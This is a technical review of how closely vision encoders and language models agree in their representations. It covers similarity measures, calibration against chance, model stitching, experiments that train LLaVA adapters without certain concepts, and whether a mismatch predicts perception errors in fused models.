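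Researchers used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, to look for the source of the disagreement. One measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), ranks all pairs of items by distance in each network and correlates the two rankings. When they kept only the three directions along which each network's vectors varied most, RSA between vision and language was 0.75. Adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55 but barely lowered the agreement between two vision encoders or two language models. The added directions were therefore not just noise. They contain detail that networks of the same kind organise similarly but that vision and language networks organise differently.

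The split between coarse agreement and fine disagreement is less clear when "coarse" means differences between classes and "fine" means differences within them. Within single ImageNet classes, RSA between vision and language was 77–85% of the RSA between two vision encoders. On class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the worst-matched pair of vision encoders. The gallery experiment is better evidence that agreement breaks down among close neighbours.

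*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) reports that the match between vision and language representations captures fine distinctions. The study used 1,000 prompts, each with two generated images and a record of which one a person preferred. It measured how well a linear formula could predict the image vectors from the text vectors, and the reverse. Prediction was better for the preferred images. But this compares the preferred images as a group with the rejected ones, so it doesn't show that the measure can pick the better image for a particular prompt. People may also have preferred some images because they were better made.

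### Do stronger language models match vision better?

The trend that Huh and colleagues found also depends on the gallery. Koepke and colleagues found that, with a million pairs, the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = 10,000, which is again 1% of the items.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original 1,024-pair test on 55 language models. They fitted a line relating benchmark performance to the match with DINOv2 in the 19 older models, then used it to predict the match for the 36 newer ones. On tests of science, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, R-squared ranged from −0.58 to −1.75. It can be negative because the line was fitted to different models, and a negative value means that guessing the newer models' average match every time would have been more accurate. The newer models' match with DINOv2 had levelled off. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the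 old trend partly continued, with R-squared values of 0.30 and 0.49. They varied only the language models, using four existing sizes of DINOv2, so better vision encoders might still raise the plateau.

Poor captions may hide part of the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision encoder. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its match with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs but 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions by people. After a language model shortened the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. Skill at arithmetic did not correlate significantly with the match. The study compared ten neighbours among 1,024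 pairs, so its result concerns coarse agreement and doesn't conflict with the collapse in larger galleries.

### How network size inflates CKA

CKA can be high even for two networks that have nothing in common. When there are few items and the vectors have many dimensions, some dimensions of one network will correlate with some of the other's by chance, and CKA adds up these correlations. For two sets of random, unrelated vectors with d dimensions and n items, CKA averages roughly d ÷ (n + d). With 1,024 items and 1,024 dimensions, that is 0.5. With 1,024 items and 8,192 dimensions, the width of some large language models, it is about 0.89.

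*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how this can create a false trend. Larger models usually have wider vectors, so their CKA scores can rise even if their representations match no better. The vectors of real networks are not random, and the inflation can be much smaller than in these examples. When Maniparambil and colleagues shuffled all their captions, for instance, CKA fell to 0.01. The mutual nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level is k ÷ (n − 1) however wide the networks are. In the original test, that was about 0.01.

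Depth inflates both measures because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A vision encoder with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 scores, and the highest of 768 scores produced by chance tends to be higher than the highest of 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure called null calibration. It estimates how high the score could get by accident. Researchers shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score:

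calibrated score = (score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

Scores below the threshold τ become zero, and scores above it are rescaled so that a perfect score stays at 1. With a threshold of 0.50, a CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is the highest over all layers, each shuffled score must be too, so researchers apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model and record the highest result. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would leave some of the inflation.

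Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They calculated how closely each measure followed the strength of the language model before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
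| CKA restricted to near neighbours (k = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappears. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, but most of the other measures of overall structure they tried fell further. All 204 pairs matched better than chance on both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score, so the networks do share some overall structure. But calibration removes most of the evidence that they share more of it as language models improve.

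The trend in shared neighbours remained, but most pairs of networks showed no match beyond chance in how close those neighbours were, as measured by a version of CKA that is sensitive to exact distances between very close items. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which items are near each other but not on a common overall geometry.

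Koepke and colleagues dispute how local this agreement is. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and their experiments suggest that this is a coarse grouping. In their view, the "local" similarity that remains after calibration and the "global" similarity that doesn't both reflect the same coarse overlap. They also point out that the short Wikipedia captions limit how high any of these scores can go.

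They are right about the neighbourhood size, and calibration cannot correct for it because shuffling captions shows whether a match is accidental but not how detailed it is. However, if both measures reflect the same overlap, their reading doesn't explain why the trend survives calibration on one and mostly disappears on the other. Later work has adopted calibration without enlarging the gallery. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calibrates the maximum over layers with 500 shuffles, but uses the same 1,024 pairs.

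### Layers, pooling and captions

The choice of layer can change which networks appear to match. Herbst and colleagues compared every layer of DINOv3 with every layer of the language model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia pairs. The best score was 0.143, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. In their comparisons, the final layers never gave the best match and were sometimes far from it. A ranking based on final layers could therefore rank a network lower only because its last layers are specialised for its training task. Using the highest score across all layers avoids this, but it may select a different layer in each network, or layers that aren't connected in the fused model. In LLaVA, for example, the image vectors enter at the language model's input, even if they match its thirtieth layer well.

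The scores also depend on pooling, the step that reduces a text or an image to one vector. When Huh and colleagues represented a caption by its last token's vector instead of the average over all its tokens, they found no strong sign of a match. For images, they used the class token, a single summary vector that the encoder produces alongside its patch vectors. LLaVA's language model receives hundreds of patch vectors, so a score based on the class token may miss information about small objects and their positions that LLaVA could use.

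A single caption is also a noisy description of an image. One person might mention the dog in a photograph and another the sofa. If a language model gives these captions very different vectors, its measured match with vision will be low, even if its average over many captions would match well. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two effects:

measured CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

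The corrected CKA is the score that averaging over unlimited captions would give. Each reliability is between 0 and 1, and text reliability is high when different captions of the same scene get similar vectors. Suppose model A has a corrected CKA of 0.40 and a text reliability of 0.9, while model B has 0.50 and 0.6. If image reliability is 1, the measured CKA is 0.36 for A (0.40 × 0.9) and 0.30 for B (0.50 × 0.6), even though B's underlying match is better.

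Kutlu found such a reversal in real models. On single captions of 5,000 video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters matched DINOv2 better than every language model with 7 billion parameters. After correction, it scored lower than the Pythia language models. In a direct test, the formula used two captions per clip to predict the CKA that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004.

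Having several captions per image can lower the nearest-neighbour score if they all go into the gallery as separate items. A caption's nearest neighbours may then be other captions of the same image, while the image's nearest neighbours are different images. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, the nearest-neighbour score at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008, but CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Averaging each image's captions first avoids this problem.

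### Which comparisons are safe?

The safest comparison is between vision encoders of the same width and depth, paired with the same language model and tested on the same images and captions. Most of the distortions then affect every encoder about equally, so even uncalibrated scores can rank them fairly. Gideoni and colleagues compared 37 encoders, 11 pretrained and 26 fine-tuned. All are ViT-B models, a standard medium size, so differences in size can't explain why some scored higher than others.

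Uncalibrated CKA is unreliable for comparing networks of different sizes. The nearest-neighbour score is much less sensitive to width, but it still needs calibration if researchers take the maximum over layers. Comparisons between language models also need several captions per image, because the models differ in how they respond to wording.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Separately trained vision and language models reached only about 0.14 on Wikipedia pairs, but Herbst and colleagues found that they scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI. Two networks of the same kind scored about 0.5. The separately trained pairs also scored higher than the two halves of CLIP, which were trained together. The neighbour score is therefore not a reliable measure of how well two networks work together.

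Ranking concepts within one model is harder still, because each concept may have only a few dozen images. With 50 photographs of umbrellas, two unrelated sets of random 1,024-dimensional vectors would have a CKA of about 0.95. Calibration would remove this inflation, but the corrected score could still be very imprecise with so few images.

### What coarse agreement means for errors of detail

Many grounding failures involve details that barely affect these scores. For example, an adversarial question in POPE might be whether there is a fork in a picture that shows only a plate. Two networks could both group photographs of dinner tables together even if neither separated those with forks from those without. Their similarity score would be high, but a model built from them could still report a fork that isn't there.

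*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related philosophical objection that correlation-based measures cannot settle what a representation is about. If a pattern in a network appears whenever a photograph shows a dinner table with a fork on it, the pattern might stand for the fork, the table or either one. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

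Colour is another example. He et al. found that turning COCO photographs grey did not lower the measured match between vision and language, whereas removing the objects or the background did. They took this as evidence that the match reflects meaning rather than surface appearance. But a model needs colour to tell a green apple from a red one. An encoder that had lost all colour information might score about as well as one that hadn't, even though a fused model built on the colour-blind encoder would make many more mistakes about colour.

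These scores are therefore more likely to predict confusion between broad kinds of scene than errors about small objects, colours or positions. Different vision encoders represent much of the fine detail in similar ways, so their vectors contain it even when they match language representations poorly. An adapter might learn to translate that detail into a form the language model can use.

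## What does joining two models with a trained adapter show?

Stitching two networks together directly tests whether an adapter can translate between them. Researchers used this method to compare image classifiers almost a decade before LLaVA.

### How stitching works

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, took two trained image classifiers and cut each one in the middle. They joined the first part of one network (the sender) to the second part of the other (the receiver) through a new layer:

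stitched model(x) = g₂(s(f₁(x)))

Here f₁ is the first part of the sender, g₂ is the second part of the receiver, and s is the new stitching layer. They froze f₁ and g₂ and trained only s, so that the combined network, which they called a "Franken-CNN", would classify photographs correctly. If it did as well as the receiver's original network, they counted the two representations as equivalent. For example, some early layers of a network trained to recognise scenes also worked inside one trained to recognise objects.

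Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the cost of the exchange:

stitching penalty = error of the stitched model − error of the original receiver

If the receiver misclassifies 5% of photographs on its own and 8% when stitched, the penalty is 3 percentage points. The stitching layer has to be simple, usually a single matrix multiplication, because a powerful layer could learn the task itself and give any sender a low penalty. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in a sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially when the sender replaced most of the receiver's layers.

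Networks of the same design stitched together well even after very different training. The penalty was at most about 3 points if they differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 if one had learned from labelled photographs and the other without labels. CKA scores were less consistent, ranging from 0.35 to 0.9 for the second kind of pair. The two measures can disagree partly because CKA compares everything in the vectors, including parts that don't matter for the task. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to one network's vectors lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can filter out the noise. Unlike CKA, stitching also depends on which network is the sender. A sender trained on more data can improve a weaker receiver even if the reverse stitch fails.

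The first stage of LLaVA's training uses the same method, with the vision encoder as the sender, the whole language model as the receiver and the adapter as the stitching layer. But researchers can't calculate a stitching penalty, because the language model can't describe photographs on its own and so provides no baseline. They can only compare one stitched model with another.

In 2022, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze a language model and three vision encoders, then trained a single linear map for each encoder to connect it to the language model. The encoders had learned from different amounts of language. BEiT had seen only images, an NF-ResNet had learned to sort images into named categories, and CLIP had learned from full captions. All three conveyed visual properties, such as an animal's size, equally well. The two that had learned from language were better at conveying which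 animal it was, such as a hippo or an elephant, and scored significantly higher on standard tests of vision and language. Merullo and colleagues concluded that language models organise concepts in a way structurally similar to vision networks, even those trained only on images.

If a model can tell that an animal is large but not what kind it is, it has to guess the name. This result therefore suggests how a poorly matched encoder might cause object hallucinations, but it doesn't show whether the problem is a mismatch or a weak encoder. BEiT might place hippos and elephants so close together that no simple map could separate them, whichever network received its output.

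### How much can a mismatch cost?

The theorem by Insulla and colleagues that links kernel alignment to stitching concerns the stitching error, which is the average squared difference between the stitched model's outputs and the right answers, using the best possible stitching layer. It limits how large this error can be:

stitching error ≤ R₂ + κ²Ã + 2κ√(ÃR₂)

R₂ is the receiver's error with its own representation. Ã measures the mismatch as the average squared error that remains when the best linear map predicts the receiver's representation of each item from the sender's. The constant κ bounds how sensitive the rest of the receiver is, so that when its input changes, its output moves at most κ times as far.

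The right-hand side is the square of √R₂ + κ√Ã. The first term reflects the errors the receiver already makes. The second reflects the slightly wrong representation it gets from the stitching layer, a difference the receiver can magnify by at most κ. Suppose R₂ is 0.04 and Ã is 0.01. With κ = 1, the stitching error can't exceed (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. With κ = 10, the limit is 1.44, which is 36 times the receiver's own error, so the bound is not very informative.

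The theorem assumes a linear stitching layer, squared errors and a known limit, κ, on the receiver's sensitivity. LLaVA-1.5 has a nonlinear adapter and is trained using log-probabilities, and κ could be enormous for a language model with dozens of layers. Insulla and colleagues show that a similar bound holds for nonlinear stitching layers, but the other two problems remain.

Ã depends on the same correlations between the two networks as kernel alignment does, but it is less strict than CKA. If two representations differ only by a stretch, CKA is below 1 but Ã is zero, so stitching adds no error. Insulla and colleagues point out that well-aligned representations are easy to stitch, but the converse may not hold. A good match can therefore rule out one source of error in principle, but the theorem gives no reason to expect errors from a bad match.

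### When does a linear map between concepts exist?

Gideoni and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and asked when no linear adapter can work. They represent a concept such as "zebra" by one vector in each network. In the vision encoder, this is the average vector of many zebra photographs. Let vᵢ be the vision vector of concept i and wᵢ its language vector. A linear map that takes every vᵢ to its wᵢ exists if and only if, for every choice of numbers aᵢ:

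Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0 implies Σ aᵢwᵢ = 0

A linear map can send every concept's vision vector to its language vector only if every linear relation among the concepts in the vision space also holds in the language space. Suppose that in the vision encoder the vector for "zebra" is the vector for "horse" plus the vector for "stripes". A linear map always sends a sum to the sum of the results, so it can put all three concepts in the right place only if zebra = horse + stripes in the language model too. The converse also holds. If every relation carries over, it is enough to take the largest possible set of concepts with no linear relations among them and map each to its language vector. All the other concepts then end up in the right place.

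The swapped square from the four-item example fails this test, which is why no linear adapter could repair it.

An analogy such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds in a network if king − queen = man − woman. To test whether vision and language share their analogies, Gideoni and colleagues took a standard set of word analogies, with 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts, and downloaded about five to ten images for each concept. For each analogy, they calculated the equivalent of queen − king + man and checked whether the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts. Every language model they tested succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision encoder less than 45%. They concluded that no linear map can preserve the concepts.

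This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because many of the concepts are hard to photograph. They include "unreasonable", "smartest" and the Croatian kuna, along with many cities and countries. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this is why the vision encoders did badly. A vision encoder that can't represent the relation between a country and its capital might still represent pizzas and umbrellas much as a language model does.

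The direction is also a problem. The theorem rules out a map from vision to language if a relation holds in vision but fails in language. The experiment mostly found the opposite, analogies that hold in language but fail in vision, and these rule out a linear map from language to vision. LLaVA's adapter goes from vision to language. An example that Gideoni and colleagues use to illustrate the theory shows the difference:

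| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second network | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |

No linear map takes the first row to the second, because D is four times A in the first network but not in the second. Dropping the second coordinate is a linear map that takes the second row to the first.

The theorem also concerns exact linear relations, which are rare among vectors with many dimensions. A ViT-B vision encoder produces vectors with 768 dimensions, so 746 concept vectors would normally have no exact linear relations. A linear map from them to any set of language vectors would then exist, but it might not work for any concept that wasn't used to build it.

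Gideoni and colleagues also proved that if every pair of concepts has the same dot product in both networks, a linear map can convert one network's representations into the other's while preserving all distances. To see how far real data are from meeting this condition, they encoded COCO photographs with DINOv3 and the captions with a small sentence encoder. In one example, two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but only 0.44 as captions, because one caption was about red double-decker buses in a UK city and the other about an old building with a spire. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the similarity was 0.97 between the captions but −0.06 between the images. The image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs, though some of these differences seem to be due to encoder mistakes.

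The typical difference between image similarity and caption similarity was 3.3 times the difference between two sentence encoders. Two vision encoders differed only 1.3 times as much as the sentence encoders did. But the two vision encoders were different sizes of DINOv3, and the two sentence encoders were also closely related. When Gideoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with CLIP's image encoder, the figure was 10.9, far higher than between DINOv3 and the sentence encoder. The measure evidently reflects differences in training as well as differences between images and text. Unequal similarities also rule out only a map that preserves distances, and an adapter can change those distances.

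Gideoni and colleagues expect the mismatch to defeat nonlinear adapters too, because images and text contain different information and no adapter can restore what is missing. In their example, a picture is filled with a single colour, and the caption "green" doesn't specify the shade. But the missing shade is mainly a problem for recovering the picture from the caption. An adapter that maps every shade of green to the same place loses detail but can still produce the right word.

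### What happens when a concept is missing from the paired data?

Given the lookup-table problem, a better test is to train an adapter without a concept and see whether it can still handle that concept. Gideoni and colleagues compare this to translation. Earlier researchers had found that a linear map fitted to some English and Spanish words could also translate words it hadn't seen, because the two languages' word vectors had similar structure. If vision and language shared enough structure, an adapter should also be able to handle objects it wasn't trained on.

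They began with a small captioning model that joined a frozen ViT-B encoder to a frozen GPT-2 through a linear adapter. They trained it on COCO photographs and captions, leaving out all pairs that involved zebras, bananas, pizzas, umbrellas or toothbrushes. They also trained a retrieval model, which chooses the best text for an image instead of writing it.

For a larger test, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with the image-only encoder in place of CLIP. They limited how much the second training stage could change the language model, so that it would be less likely to forget concepts it already knew. They also added ten concepts, including broccoli, violins and volcanoes, for a total of 15. They trained three versions of the model, each without five of the concepts, so that no version lost too much data.

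To remove a concept, the researchers deleted every pair whose text named the object, then used CLIP to find and delete images that probably showed it, such as a zebra captioned as a giraffe. This removed at most 9% of the data. To test the models, they collected about 100 photographs of each concept and asked LLaVA "What is in this image?" They counted an answer as correct if it contained the concept's name.

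Each half of the models could handle the concepts on its own. The vision encoders had learned to classify all of them, and after training, LLaVA's language model could still answer text questions about them, such as which horse-like animal has black and white stripes.

The table gives the share of photographs in which each model identified the concept, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all the data |
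|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% (0.2–9.2) | 81.0% (47.3–99.4) |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% (0.0–3.0) | 84.0% (57.9–98.6) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% (11.9–32.8) | 87.3% (80.0–94.1) |

The intervals for the small models are wide because they cover only five concepts, but the effect is large in every case. LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder and all the data reached 95.3%, so replacing the encoder on its own lowered the score relatively little.

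Many of the wrong answers were object hallucinations. LLaVA described a woman with an umbrella as holding a colourful kite, and it called a zebra a "black and white striped giraffe", so the adapter evidently conveyed the stripes but not the kind of animal. But an answer can fail to name an object without being unfaithful. The model described one pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", which is reasonable but counted as a miss. The drop from 87.3% to 21.5% therefore measures lost naming ability, and the rise in unfaithful answers was probably smaller.

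More complex adapters did not help. Gideoni and colleagues repeated the small captioning experiment with a two-layer network and with an attention-based adapter, which can combine information from different parts of the image. Accuracy on the missing concepts was 2.0% and 2.2%, compared with 1.2% for the linear adapter. When trained on all the data, every version scored between 84.0% and 85.9%. The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the missing concepts and then lost them, but the best result at any point in training was only 7.2% for captioning and 10.3% for retrieval.

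### Why did the larger model do better?

LLaVA's 21.5% could mean that scale partly solves the problem, but Gideoni and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that LLaVA guessed from context. Its answers are longer, and a description of a bathroom might mention a toothbrush even if the model hadn't recognised one. When they asked it to name only the main object, in at most eight tokens, accuracy fell only to 19.6%, so guessing from context can't explain most of its success.

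The other explanation is data leakage, which is harder to rule out. Their first filter removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", so about 20 image-text pairs stayed in the data, and LLaVA became much better at detecting toothbrushes. Even after they fixed this, LLaVA recognised pizzas far more often than any other missing concept, which might mean that some pizza images were still in the data. When they used a stricter image filter, accuracy fell by about half. This fits leakage, but a stricter filter also removes images that only resemble the concept, and those might have helped the model legitimately.

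The toothbrush mistake also suggests that the failure is easy to repair for any one object with little data. If 20 examples make a clear difference, the problem should mostly affect objects that are rare in the paired data. Counting how often each object appears in the training captions might then be as good a way to predict which objects a model will get wrong as measuring the mismatch.

Gideoni and colleagues regard this experiment as their main causal evidence, because they had predicted the failure from the theory. The adapters did fail to generalise to objects that both halves of the model knew, but a mismatch isn't the only possible cause. Training data determine a linear map only in the directions that the data cover. If umbrellas differ from everything else in a direction that no other image uses, the adapter's output for that direction is arbitrary, even if a map that works for every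 concept exists.

A CLIP encoder could help separate these explanations, because it has already learned to match images with text. If a CLIP-based LLaVA trained without the same concepts could still name them, that would support the mismatch explanation. But the CLIP-based LLaVA in the published comparison was trained with all the concepts.

### Can a stitch work when the representations differ?

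A successful stitch also has several possible causes. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small image classifier could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. Early layers normally respond to simple features such as edges, so a late layer's output shouldn't resemble what they produce. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the stitching layer produced a representation that happened to lead to the right answers but differed from the one the second classifier normally uses at that point.

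*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) took this much further. The sender had learned only to tell plain patches of colour apart, while the receiver recognised handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. Smith and colleagues assigned each of ten colours to a digit, so red might count as 0 and green as 1, and trained a stitching layer on the patches. The stitched model gave the assigned digit with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although no image contained a digit.

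They then replaced the sender with random vectors, generated in one cluster for each class, and these also stitched successfully into the digit network. They inserted clustered noise into a classifier for ordinary photographs too, whose own accuracy was 76.1%. The noise scored below 5% at the first two insertion points, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that. They also connected a photograph classifier to a network that identified birds from their songs. At the final layer, the stitched model sorted photographs into ten arbitrary "birds" with 88.4% accuracy, higher than the 78.0% the birdsong network achieved on real birdsong.

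Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's vectors form well-separated clusters. The stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a place that the receiver associates with the right class, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they added more noise, which made the clusters overlap. Insulla and colleagues proved something similar for the simplest case, in which the rest of the receiver is a single linear layer. The stitching error then depends on how well the sender's representation suits the task, and not on the receiver's representation.

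A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because either no good map exists or training didn't find it. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might have let the noise work in earlier layers. They also found that stitching a network to itself could raise its accuracy, so even a simple stitching layer can itself contribute to accuracy.

For fused models, this weakens Merullo and colleagues' conclusion. A vision encoder that works with a language model after one linear map must separate the things that the captions distinguish, but it needn't organise them as the language model does. The comparison is limited because Smith and colleagues mostly used tasks with a fixed list of classes, and matching clusters one by one is harder when the output is a sentence about a new combination of objects. Still, hundreds of thousands of training pairs give an adapter many chances to memorise common objects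 separately.

Gideoni and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it tests concepts that the adapter never saw. Learning that red means 0 and green means 1 doesn't help the adapter work out what purple means. But the experiment is weaker evidence about everyday errors, because a fused model can describe familiar objects accurately even if its two halves are badly matched, as long as its training data included enough examples of those objects.

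### Stricter tests

Several researchers have tried to design a stitching test that clustered noise couldn't pass. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, check whether two networks also ignore the same differences between images. For each training photograph, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender gives it almost the same vectors as the photograph, although a person could easily tell the two images apart. They train the stitching layer on these synthetic images, using the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and then test it on real photographs.

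The stitching layer learns something useful if the receiver relies on the same features as the sender, because the receiver then responds to the synthetic image much as it would to the photograph. Otherwise, its response to the synthetic image has little to do with the photograph, and the stitch fails on real photographs.

In one experiment, the sender had learned from photographs with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class, while the receiver had learned from ordinary photographs. Their later layers scored as highly similar under standard stitching. In the stricter test, agreement quickly fell to chance, while networks that differed only in their starting weights kept more of their similarity. Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's internal vectors instead of the correct labels. This usually gave lower similarity scores, but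 without the synthetic images the layer could still exploit coloured pixels that neither network had seen before.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) requires the exchange to work in both directions. An ordinary stitch can use parts of the sender's vectors that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the information affecting its behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from one network to the other, reverses the rotation and lets the second network continue. For example, if one network has counted three objects and the other five, and they store the count in interchangeable ways, copying from the first to the second should make the second respond three times. Copying in the other direction should make the first respond five times. Grant tested this mainly on small networks trained to count,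 but also compared versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

Neither study included a fused vision-language model, and adapting the tests to one would be difficult. The test by Athanasiadis and colleagues requires the receiver's own response to an image, which a language model can't provide without an adapter. Grant's method requires two networks that perform comparable tasks, but a vision encoder such as DINOv2 only produces vectors. A researcher could substitute the language model's response to a caption, but then any detail missing from the caption would look like a difference between the networks.

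## Do models with better-matched components make fewer errors?

Fused models whose vision encoder and language model match better tend to score higher on benchmarks. But most of this evidence is about general accuracy, which also depends on reasoning, world knowledge and the ability to read text in images. Only a few researchers have compared mismatch with faithfulness directly, and their results are less clear and come from few models.

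An ideal experiment would change only the match between the model's vision and language components. In practice, researchers swap one vision encoder for another or change the training, which also changes what the model can see and how well it has learned to answer questions. Any of these changes could produce both a better match and fewer errors.

### The comparison of 37 models

Gideoni and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, using their 37 LLaVA models. Some of the 11 pretrained encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images with text, while others learned from photographs sorted into classes or from images alone. The 26 fine-tuned encoders are versions of these networks adapted for narrow tasks, such as detecting watermarks, telling whether someone's eyes are closed or classifying chest X-rays.

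The researchers compared each encoder's nearest-neighbour score with the finished model's results on six benchmarks. Four cover tasks that fused models often fail, and the last two are controls:

| Benchmark | Task | Does a wrong answer mean the model was unfaithful to the image? |
|---|---|---|
| VLMBias | Count things in altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs | Yes, since the picture shows the right number |
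| MMVP | Tell apart images that CLIP represents as similar | Usually |
| VLMBlind | Solve simple geometric tasks, such as tracing a route on a subway map | Often, though the model may see the lines and lose its place |
| Winoground | Match images with similarly worded captions that mean different things | Partly, since it also tests understanding of the captions |
| Bongard | Find the rule that separates two sets of shapes | Not necessarily, since it mainly tests reasoning |
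| OmniSpatial | Reason about space in images | Not necessarily |

Models with better-matched encoders tended to do better on the first four benchmarks, but the correlation was close to zero on the two controls, which test reasoning. Gideoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the better-matched encoders aren't simply better overall, because a better encoder should have helped on the controls too.

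The controls may not be able to show that. If the puzzles were too hard for all 37 models, the models' scores would hardly differ, so nothing would correlate with them. A stronger check would measure how well each encoder does at purely visual tasks, such as classifying or counting objects, and test whether the match still predicts errors among encoders that do equally well.

The fine-tuned encoders make this check more important, because narrow training can erase much of what a network learned earlier. An encoder retrained on chest X-rays might no longer separate chickens from ducks, which would lower both its match with language and its benchmark scores. The errors would then come from lost visual information, which even a perfect adapter couldn't restore.

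Fine-tuned versions of the same network also tend to resemble each other, so 37 models provide less evidence than 37 independent ones would. To see how much this could matter, suppose the correlation between match and accuracy were 0.5. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a quantity z:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

If researchers repeated the study with new models, z would vary with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of independent models. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549. With 37 models, the 95% interval for z is 0.549 ± 0.336, which converts back to a correlation between 0.21 and 0.71. With only the 11 original networks, the interval would be −0.14 to 0.85, which includes zero. The true uncertainty for the 37 models probably lies between these two.

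The study supports a link between mismatch and misperceiving what an image shows. It doesn't measure object hallucination in captions, because none of the six benchmarks tests free-form image descriptions.

### A "law" of vision representation

Yang and colleagues proposed a "Law of Vision Representation", a formula that estimates a fused model's accuracy from two scores. The A score reflects how well the language model predicts the correct caption. The C score measures how well the encoder matches corresponding points in two images, such as the left ears of two different cats. It is the share of points that the encoder places close enough to the right spot.

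Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of model with 15 vision representations. Seven came from single encoders, including CLIP at two image resolutions. Six came from diffusion models, which normally generate images, and two combined CLIP with DINOv2. They then fitted this formula to the benchmark results:

accuracy ≈ w₀ + w₁A + w₂C + w₃A² + w₄AC + w₅C²

On four general vision benchmarks, the average R-squared was 94.06%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a formula with six adjustable weights can fit 15 points fairly well by accident. Yang and colleagues checked this by replacing the real scores with random numbers:

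| Scores used | R-squared, linear formula | R-squared, quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 4.03% | 36.90% |
| C score | 39.02% | 56.56% |
| A score | 80.53% | 91.48% |
| A and C scores | 80.55% | 94.06% |

The random result for the quadratic formula is about what chance predicts. With p weights besides the constant and n data points, meaningless predictors give an average R-squared of p ÷ (n − 1), which here is 5 ÷ 14, or 36%. A standard correction for this is:

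adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) ÷ (n − p − 1)

This gives 90.8% for the A and C scores together and 90.1% for the A score alone, which needs only two weights besides the constant. The fit is far better than chance, but the C score adds almost nothing, so the "law" is largely a finding about the A score.

This result isn't strong evidence that mismatch matters, because the A score doesn't measure only mismatch. A partly trained model's skill at predicting captions also depends on the quality of the encoder and the adapter. The score is useful for forecasting which models will do better, but it doesn't explain why they do.

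The 15 representations also fall into a few families. Yang and colleagues note that models built only on DINOv2 or an image generator often do worse than models built on CLIP and its relatives. Any score that separated those families would fit the results fairly well, even if it couldn't rank the representations within a family.

A harder test of the formula is to predict the performance of models that weren't used to fit it. Yang and colleagues simulated a researcher who can train only four of the 15 models and then uses the formula to predict which of the 15 is best. The best model was among the formula's top three predictions 87.72% of the time, averaged over six benchmarks. Four models chosen at random would include the best one only 26.7% of the time. The comparison favors the formula, which gets three predictions on top of the four training runs, but the difference is large.

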